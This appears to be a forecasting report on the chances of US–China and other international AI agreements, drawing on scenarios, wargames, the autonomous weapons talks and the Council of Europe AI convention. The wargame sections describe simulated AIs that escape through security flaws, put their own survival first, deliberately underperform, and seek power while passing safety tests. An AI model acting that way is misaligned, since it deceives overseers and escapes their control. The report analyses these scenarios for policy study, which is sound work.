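Unlike *AI 2027*, the newer scenario comes with probabilities. Hamamoto reports that five of its authors put the chance of Plan A at 3–15% and the chance of a nearly full-speed race at 25–50%. In the later interview, the range for "Plan A or something like it" is 5–20%. The authors' probability for any US–China treaty should be higher than their probability for Plan A, because an indefinite halt to frontier AI, which they count separately, would probably need an agreement too. A race could also still end in a late treaty like those in *AI 2027*.

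A deal like Plan A could also happen without a treaty. Kokotajlo doesn't expect the two governments to "sign a big treaty" and go home. He compares the deal to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. If he is right, even a successful Plan A could fail the test for legal force.

### Objections to the deal

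*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan could fail, starting with the collapse of the initial treaty. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman gives a reason to expect that collapse. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

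Kokotajlo replies that the leading country also has reasons to stop. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people, and that superintelligence could let a president end American democracy. If American leaders believed this, they would think they had much less to lose by giving up the lead than Friedman assumes. The disagreement is therefore largely about what those leaders will believe by 2029, which Plan A takes as an assumption.

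Another objection concerns the penalty for breaking the deal. In Plan A, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its in Mongolia, so each would lose them if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that governments would hesitate to sign without a procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything. This gap is real, but negotiators could fill it more easily than they could overcome Friedman's objection, because many treaties already have such procedures.

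### What added detail does to probability

A short calculation shows how quickly added details lower the probability of a story. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI automates its own research by the end of 2027. If it does, there is a 40% chance that strong evidence of misalignment becomes public. Given both, there is a 40% chance that the leading American company slows down, and given all three, a 25% chance that the United States and China sign a treaty in 2028. The chance of the whole story is:

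0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.012

The combined probability is 1.2%, although no single step looks far-fetched. Assuming a further 50% chance that the AIs negotiate the treaty in secret lowers it to 0.6%.

Adding details to a scenario cannot make it more likely, but people often feel that it does because the details make the scenario easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* feeling that a treaty in 2028 is quite likely may be making the same mistake.

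The 1.2% covers only one route to a treaty, so it doesn't imply that a treaty is very unlikely. The same forecaster could consistently give a treaty a 15% chance by 2035 after counting all the other routes, including ordinary negotiations too dull for a published scenario.

A scenario can also include a treaty because its plot or purpose requires one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the deal removes the only AI that could have opposed Agent-5, OpenBrain's latest system, and so clears the way for the takeover. In the slowdown ending, it settles the conflict with China, which makes a hopeful outcome possible. Plan A includes a treaty because it recommends one. Both endings of *AI 2027* also reflect the view that two superintelligent systems would rather bargain than fight, and the authors may well hold that view sincerely. Even so, the number of scenarios that contain a treaty is weak evidence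 of how likely one is.

### What a scenario adds to a bare probability

The AI Futures Project defends its method with an argument it calls "scenario scrutiny". It argues that many policy proposals sound reasonable until someone tries to write a detailed and believable story in which they succeed. A 16% forecast for a treaty by 2030 may rest on an impossible timetable that readers can't see. The writer of a story has to specify when the inspectors arrive and what they can check, so readers can object to a particular step. For example, Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. If governments start work on it only after agreeing to a deal in 2029, they will have to rely on cruder checks at first, as they do in the story.

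In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact estimates to plan around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. The same reasoning supports preparing for a treaty negotiation that has only a 5% chance of happening, but it doesn't make the negotiation more likely.

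Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, and scenarios are a good source of them. Based on Plans A and C, a forecaster could ask how likely the United States is to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres if China offers the same in return. The forecaster could then combine that estimate with the chance of such an offer. The two estimates would be easier to examine than a single guess about a treaty.

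Scenarios may also make a treaty more likely than it was when they were written, if they persuade officials that a race would end badly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President J. D. Vance. Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

Even a carefully written scenario is weakened by having the same people decide what both governments do. To reduce this problem, *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which different players made the decisions for each side.

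## Wargames in which players try to reach an AI agreement

In a wargame about AI, people play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and respond to one another's moves over several turns, each representing a longer period. Players often have private information, such as how advanced their own AI is or what its goals are. A facilitator decides the results of their moves. For example, if the American and Chinese players agree to cap training runs and one of them cheats, the facilitator rules on whether the other finds out. After the game, the players discuss it in a debrief, where they may learn for the first time what the others were hiding.

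A deal in a wargame usually needs the consent of players with different goals, so it can fail for reasons the scenario's writers didn't plan. How easily players can reach a deal depends on the set-up, which differs a lot between the three series below.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project games | RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Governments and AI developers | Governments, companies, the AI safety community, the AI itself | Senior US officials only |
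| Length | Four to five hours | Six hours or more | Two hours |
| Time covered | 2026 to 2027 in one game | A few months per half-hour round | About a week in one scenario |

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a tabletop game with firmer rules a year later. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a typical game has four teams, which play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All of them are trying to build AI that would transform the world. In one version of the rules, each team has scores for hard power, soft power and budget. Each turn, the team assigns its researchers to projects and takes two other actions, whose results the facilitator decides. The board shows which research papers and products a team can unlock next.

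The game's three lead facilitators have reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, answering questions from an independent expert. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did problems with making them hold. The review shows that players often think of a deal and find it worth trying. But the facilitators were describing patterns they remembered, so their review doesn't establish how often players reached a deal or how often one would survive.

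### A game in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in September 2025, describes one Intelligence Rising game that ended without a deal. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University, moderated the game.

Within the first hour, in the simulated year 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The American team could have offered to lift the ban if China accepted limits on AI training and inspectors to check them, but TIME reports no such offer.

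The teams then made a series of research breakthroughs that put human-level AI within reach by 2027. None of them spent anything on safety that turn. Gruetzemacher warned that an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, and that the world might stand a chance if the teams collaborated. This was probably the best opportunity for an agreement. Gruetzemacher decided the consequences of the players' actions, so the warning that racing would end in disaster was far more reliable than any a real government is likely to get.

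The teams kept racing because each doubted the others' intentions. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped through security flaws and eventually wiped out humanity.

The players knew about the danger, so a way to check what the other teams were doing might have helped more than another warning. However, losing a game has no real consequences, and some players may have raced because it was more fun than negotiating. The ending is also weak evidence about real AI because, as TIME points out, the rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is likely to be dangerous. Gruetzemacher wants players to leave with a "more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong", and a game that ended in a treaty would give them less of that sense.

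### The AI Futures Project's games

In the AI Futures Project's wargame, one person plays the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by Adler, describes a game with about a dozen people, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented the entire AI safety community. AI progressed at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which made it a system that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

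Because players don't know an AI's hidden values, they can mistake a safe AI for a hostile one, or the reverse. In one game, the Western AI was on humanity's side, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever they tried to bring out its full abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which they took as a sign of hostility. After the game, its player explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. Real governments could also misread an AI, and become more willing to make an agreement because a safe AI alarmed them, or less willing because an unsafe one reassured them.

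Two other games had opposite outcomes depending on which government wanted the deal. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, much as in Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the more worried and competent one, and it would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. The other human players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. China could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

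According to someone who played in both, the difference came from what each country could expect without a deal. The United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, while China could expect to lose and so would accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the future. When China made the proposal, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned about a takeover. Even Brazil, an economic partner, was afraid to support China against the United States. Safety tests at the American companies also gave the American government no reason to worry, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided while it sought power.

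These results fit the argument for Plan A, that China would accept an American offer, and they also fit the race ending of *AI 2027*, where Washington rejects a Chinese offer. But they are weak confirmation, because the same organisation produced both scenarios and ran the games. Tabletop exercises also helped to shape *AI 2027*, which then set the pace of AI progress in Adler's game. One game of each kind is too few to separate the effect of the set-up from that of the players' skill. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side in "Optimal China" could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier.

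Other games have ended differently. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* mentions one that Kokotajlo helped organise, in which the United States and China went to war even though the AIs were fairly benign. In another, the governments reached no agreement, but the AIs, which were all misaligned, refused to build superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it.

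### Why a count of agreements is not a probability

Suppose an organiser runs 40 games and the players reach an agreement in 18 of them, or 45%. In half the games, the American president wants a pause, and 16 of those 20 end in an agreement. In the other half the president has no such wish, and only 2 of 20 do. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of a president who wants a pause should weight the two groups accordingly:

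0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

The 45% mostly reflects the organiser's decision to give half the games a president who wants a pause. Even the 17% is only as reliable as the rates used to calculate it. Both percentages also depend on how facilitators rule. If facilitators decide that inspectors would catch most cheating, players have more reason to sign.

It is also unclear whether players reach agreements more or less often than real governments would. An American player can admit Chinese inspectors in five minutes, without persuading the Senate, the armed forces or the companies that own the data centres. People who give up a day for a game about AI may also be more worried about AI than most politicians. On the other hand, players have no staff to work out the details and no months to build trust, and they don't suffer the consequences of a war.

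Readers also hear about only some of the games, and players are more likely to write about dramatic ones. Suppose 10 of 40 games end in war or extinction. If players publish accounts of half of these but only a tenth of the other 30, readers will see five disasters and three calmer games. They would think that 63% of games end in disaster, when the true figure is 25%.

### The game's clock

Wargames provide almost no evidence about when an agreement might arrive, because the designer decides when the story starts and how fast AI improves. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. If each half-hour round covers three months, the players had three rounds, or 90 minutes, to reach a deal before then. At that pace, the four years of negotiation in Guest's estimate would take 16 rounds, or eight hours, which is longer than many of these games last. To reach a deal, players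 therefore have to negotiate much faster than governments normally do.

A game can still show that a move came too late. Kokotajlo thinks China should have pushed for a deal earlier, which could be tested by starting the same game two years before superintelligence and seeing whether China does better. The result would show whether the shortage of time or China's weak bargaining position was the bigger obstacle, though it wouldn't give a date for a treaty.

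### What American officials lacked in RAND's exercises

All the participants in RAND's exercises are on the American side. In most of the exercises described here, they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. There is no Chinese team, so participants can't conclude an agreement, but they can recommend one and find out what they would need for it. Girven, who works on the series, says RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by late 2025, and describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts its simulations in the hundreds and says they are meant to prepare international partners, among others.

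*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants most concerned about safety favoured steps towards an understanding with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American development.

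This supports Kokotajlo's side of his dispute with Friedman over whether Washington would give up its lead. Kokotajlo's view is that people who take the danger seriously become more willing to do so. It doesn't show how many real leaders would take the danger seriously. Participants also had trouble judging whether the technical claims by China and the company were true. An official who can't judge such claims could reject a deal because of a Chinese breakthrough that never happened.

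The clearest evidence about what officials lack comes from Robot Insurgency, a scenario that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times for *Infinite Potential*. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

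Participants' approach to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted to include China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to prepare for a conflict with China while cooperating closely with it.

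Forecasts of a treaty after an AI accident should therefore account for whether governments can tell what caused it. Suppose the chance of a treaty is 40% if investigators quickly trace an attack to a rogue AI, but 2% if the US government continues to suspect China. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance after an attack is 21%. Better tools for tracing attacks could raise that figure even if accidents became no more likely and neither government became friendlier.

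All four groups also said that cooperation with China would be vital against the rogue AI, and that a back channel to Beijing set up in advance would help. Participants in one exercise said the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so a hotline that relied on ordinary networks might fail. Officials could use a back channel to discuss a substantive agreement, though the channel would not be one itself, since it limits nothing.

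All four groups asked for a back channel, but this is limited evidence that most groups would. If only half of all such groups would ask for one, all four would still do so about 6% of the time. The scenario also pushes participants towards that answer by making the threat global. Still, identifying a missing tool takes less evidence than estimating a probability. Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. If a single group discovers that it has no secure way to reach Beijing, officials can check whether the real government has the same problem.

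Discoveries like this are more useful when the participants know how government works. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The share of officials ranged from one of 12 people in the third exercise to everyone in the fourth. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials.

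The White House has also held exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began planning in 2022 for the possible arrival of AGI. Representatives of the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, among others, met in the Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. These participants were much closer to the real decisions than the players in Paris, but the details are classified and Sullivan won't disclose how the exercises ended.

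Smith and colleagues suggest that future participants in Robot Insurgency might be able to trace the attack quickly. This would make it possible to test how much quick tracing matters, but the test would need many runs. Suppose seven out of ten groups with this ability recommend working with China in the first turn, compared with three out of ten groups without it. Even if the ability made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. With 20 groups of each kind and the same proportions, the figure would fall to about 3%. Each exercise takes two hours, so an organisation that has already run hundreds could run that many.

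## The autonomous weapons treaty that was due by 2026

The expected treaty on autonomous weapons has been the longest test of any dated expectation about an AI agreement. Diplomats have been discussing limits on these weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026, governments agreed only to spend two more years drafting a text that might not be binding.

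An autonomous weapons treaty would limit one use of AI, but it would probably fail the verification test for a substantive agreement. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, because they may differ only in software. The talks are still useful evidence because the states that opposed binding rules include the United States, whose consent a frontier AI agreement would need.

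### From expert meetings to a deadline

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the talks began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. No government had promised a treaty, and the meetings' task was only "to discuss the questions".

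In 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) describes their position as more nuanced than a blanket prohibition, because they wanted to ban only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. They thought such weapons were years rather than decades away, but gave no date for the treaty.

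In December 2016, the CCW's five-yearly review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to the UN's *Final report* (2017). Any party could take part, but the group could only make recommendations. Five years later, the next review conference also ended without a mandate to negotiate. Verity Coyle, a campaigner for a ban, told Fortune (2021) that this was "an exciting moment", because the 60 or so countries in favour could now start a parallel process without a consensus rule. Human Rights Watch (2022) urged them to do so. *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, called a legal framework "inevitable" but gave no date.

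In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, and that October he repeated the call with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The deadline was a demand rather than a forecast, but it suited the calendar of the CCW, whose next review conference was due that year.

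The CCW's parties never adopted this timetable. In November 2023, they told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The group was to do this "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*), so the elements could belong to a treaty or to voluntary guidelines. Even if the group fulfilled its mandate, it would end 2026 with only parts of a possible text. It was already clear from the mandate in 2023 that the CCW was very unlikely to produce a treaty by Guterres's deadline.

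*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, which is an easier target than having a treaty by then. Governments missed the easier target too.

### Growing support

The campaign gained ground after 2023. Officials from 96 countries attended the UN General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Mark Leon Goldberg, a journalist who has covered the UN for nearly 20 years, reported on the talks for two days and concluded that a binding treaty was "very much within reach". In September 2025, 42 states declared an urgent need to act.

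The number of countries that support a treaty depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries favour a binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted only 76 that were ready to start negotiating. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, which is 55% of the states entitled to take part in CCW decisions. Stop Killer Robots' count reached 98 in November, but it included states that were merely open to negotiating.

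Some observers paid more attention to the opponents. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, predicted "a long road ahead" even after a productive meeting, because states still disagreed about basic definitions. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, saw some momentum but warned that individual great powers could block any decision. In March 2026 even the expert group was only discussing whether to agree on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations later, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

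### Forecasts of a ban

In an early Metaculus question, *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge*, Anthony (2018) asked how many of the ten leading AI companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, which each company could do without anyone else's consent. The 96 forecasters expected about six to make the promise, but only two did.

The question with the longest record is Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), which is still open and covers whether the country will sign a ban before 2031. The median of 46 forecasters was 11% in December 2024, and by October 2025 the median had fallen to 5%. If the chance of signing in any given month had stayed the same, ten months without a treaty would have lowered the median only to about 9.5%, so most of the fall reflects forecasters changing their minds. During those months, the General Assembly met and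 42 states called for urgent action. Forecasters had good reason to discount the campaign's momentum, because the question was about the United States, where a new administration had taken office in January 2025.

The question's wording could also make it hard to resolve, because states join a CCW protocol by notifying the UN of their consent, without signing it first. If the United States joined one in 2030, a judge would have to decide whether that counts as signing a treaty.

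The question *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* on Manifold, a play-money site, had a much shorter deadline. It required a treaty signed by states with at least half of the world's population. In February 2025, with less than two months left, traders gave it a 29% chance, although no government had begun formal negotiations. No such treaty existed when the deadline passed.

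A distant deadline might explain the price in Manifold's moratorium market, but it can't explain this one, because a trader who bought "no" at 71 cents in February would have made 41% within weeks. Thin trading is the more likely reason. The criteria were also harder to meet than they look. One commenter pointed out that China and India have 1.4 billion people each, so a treaty without them would need nearly everyone else.

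Forecasters on Metaculus have also estimated when a G20 country will field fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2025, the median date among 17 forecasters was May 2031, with a one-in-four chance that it would happen by April 2029. Together, the two forecasts imply that major armies will probably have these weapons before the United States agrees to ban them.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and should have ended on 20 November. Together, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) describe the four plans that governments brought.

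| Proposal | Task | Time allowed | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiate a treaty | One year | Yes |
| Chair of the conference | Negotiate a protocol | Two years | Yes |
| United Kingdom, Germany, France | Negotiate an instrument | – | Open |
| United States | Hold talks on an agreement | Five years | No |
| Adopted on 21 November | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | Two years | Open |

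The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. Most participating governments replied that the law was not written with automated targeting in mind, according to the legal news service Jurist. The Red Cross also considers the existing law insufficient.

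Russia's first objections were procedural. Before the conference, a senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Moscow planned to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from speaking. A dispute over observers' rights stalled the conference on its first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the chair's plan for a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the plan's main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative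 to "protocol".

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would mainly spell out existing law. Delegates did not seem to know what the term meant. During the night, supporters of a treaty made more and more concessions to try to win over Russia and the United States. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding "elements".

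By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. It did so in the last few hours, by removing the word "negotiate" from a draft that had already stopped guaranteeing a binding result. If Russia had accepted the 2 a.m. version, governments would have had a firmer mandate, but they would still have had to settle the legal status later, and American opposition to binding rules would have remained.

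Delegates also heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no concession on content could have kept the reference to negotiations, and the majority gave up the binding protocol without getting anything in return.

According to Jurist, the adopted mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide after the draft is finished. Washington did not get everything it asked for. The mandate it proposed would have ruled out a binding result and lasted until 2031.

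### Why majority support says little about the date

Any party to the CCW can block a decision by formally objecting, so a treaty's chance of success depends on the most reluctant states. Gaining supporters helps less than it would in a body that decides by majority.

Suppose that 125 of the 128 parties would accept a binding protocol and that the United States, Russia and Israel each have a 20% chance of accepting one. If the three decide independently, the chance that none of them objects is:

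0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008

That is less than 1%. If the three always decide the same way, the chance is 20%. Neither figure depends on whether 70 or 98 of the other 125 are enthusiastic supporters. A forecaster estimating the date would learn more from one policy change in Moscow than from thirty new endorsements.

Broad support can still have an indirect effect, because a government that objects alone takes all the blame, and some governments would rather stay silent. This pressure may explain why the United States accepted a mandate that leaves a binding result possible. It had much less effect on Russia, which held out through the night against nearly everyone.

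CCW protocols bind only the parties that accept them, but a state that doesn't plan to join a protocol still has a reason to veto it. Once adopted, the protocol would set a standard for judging everyone's weapons, including those of states outside it, and could make allies and suppliers reluctant to help those states.

The CCW's record is poor. Its parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a conflict. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, was therefore only slightly too harsh when it reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. In 2006 the parties failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines "after five years of intensive work", as Austria's delegate complained in UN records. A draft protocol on cluster munitions failed in 2011.

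### A treaty without the main military powers

Governments that want a ban can also agree on one without those that don't, as they did with landmines. When CCW talks in 1996 produced restrictions instead of a ban, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they adopted a complete ban the following year. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions after CCW talks failed in 2006.

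A treaty among willing states could come much sooner because none of the states negotiating it would want to block it. *Next Steps towards Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Minor, 2025) argues that a broad group of countries could already negotiate one, and that it would reduce risks even if some states stayed out. The landmine ban partly supports this. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban helped make the weapon disreputable, and legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped.

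Autonomous weapons look harder to ban than landmines. Most armies could give up anti-personnel mines without much loss, but the leading military powers expect autonomous weapons to give them an advantage over one another. The landmine ban has also lost members that feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all withdrawn since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A state facing Russian autonomous drones would have a similar reason to leave a treaty banning autonomous weapons, or never to join it.

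Such a treaty would restrain its members, could discourage their companies from supplying parts, and would give campaigners a standard to cite. But it would not directly limit the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale, and it would fail this report's membership test because the United States would almost certainly stay out. China's position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify.

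The outside route has also fallen short of expectations. Five years after Coyle hoped that supporters would start a parallel process, they have held discussions at the General Assembly but have not begun to negotiate a treaty. Many apparently still prefer a weak process with the great powers to a strong one without them. Løvold thinks the November result leaves serious governments no choice but to go elsewhere. Campaigners said much the same in 2021 and 2022, so a forecaster should wait until a government invites others to a negotiating conference before raising the estimate much.

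### Failure or first step

Campaigners regard the November outcome as a failure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got the process they wanted, because either can veto any later move towards binding rules in the CCW.

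The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed it but acknowledged that people could see it positively or negatively. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still work (*Killer robots*, 2026). These officials and negotiators had reasons to defend the process, and campaigners had reasons to keep up the pressure.

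The wording gives the optimists some support, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the old one covered only "elements of an instrument". A vague mandate has also led to binding law before. In December 2002 the CCW's parties told an expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without specifying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted it as a protocol. However, that mandate did include the word "negotiate", and cleaning up old munitions threatened no major power's plans for future weapons.

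The two readings give similar forecasts for 2028. One new protocol in 30 years is a rate of about 3.3% a year, which gives a 6% chance of another in any two-year period. The drafting mandate justifies a higher estimate, but the declared opposition of the United States and Russia outweighs it. The timing is also awkward, because CCW parties usually meet in November and would probably decide on the text's legal status within weeks of the 2028 American presidential election, with the current administration still in office. A chance of about 3% for a binding protocol by the end of that year seems reasonable, and even an optimist would find it hard to justify more than 10%.

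A non-binding text by 2028 is much more likely. The expert group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the United States prefers to start with guidelines. Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments have become stuck on whether to have a treaty and need a more nuanced approach. If many of them come to agree, guidelines could be the main result of the next two years. To win consensus, the guidelines would probably have to require little of the major powers.

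The two readings lead to different forecasts after 2028. If the mandate was a first step, the next would be to turn the guidelines into a protocol, perhaps under new leaders in Washington or Moscow. A protocol adopted in 2030 would still not take effect until six months after 20 states had accepted it. If the mandate was a failure, its expiry could finally push willing states to negotiate elsewhere. Assuming a 40% chance that they start negotiating by 2029, and a 60% chance that they then adopt a treaty by the end of 2031, the chance of a treaty by this route is 24%, several times higher than the chance of a binding CCW protocol by 2028.

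The 24% is not a reason to raise the forecast that the United States will sign a ban before 2031. Metaculus forecasters put that chance at 5% in October 2025. If they were right, it would have fallen to about 4% over the next 14 months simply because less time remained. After the conference, 2% is easier to defend, because American diplomats could have accepted a binding mandate that most other governments wanted but argued for a non-binding one.

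## The Council of Europe convention, a binding AI treaty that most forecasts do not count

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A separate group of states drafted it in about two years while governments argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it the same day. But it would settle almost none of the forecasting questions about an AI agreement, because it sets no limit on frontier AI and China has not joined.

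### Negotiation and signature

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. According to the Council, one committee began studying in 2019 whether an AI treaty was feasible, and another took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. The member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China took no part. The negotiators were supposed to finish by November 2023 but finished in March 2024. Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

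The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists ten signatories on the opening day, 5 September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Eight more signed by the end of 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, the last of them Albania in June. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, but if they count through the EU's signature, the 21 signatories represent 47 countries.

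### Why it is not yet in force

To take effect, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the Council of Europe. So far only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members.

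The Dutch database showed no other ratification in October 2026, and the Council of Europe had announced none by 24 November. The convention could take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, if four more signatories, including three members, ratified it before the end of December, which is very unlikely.

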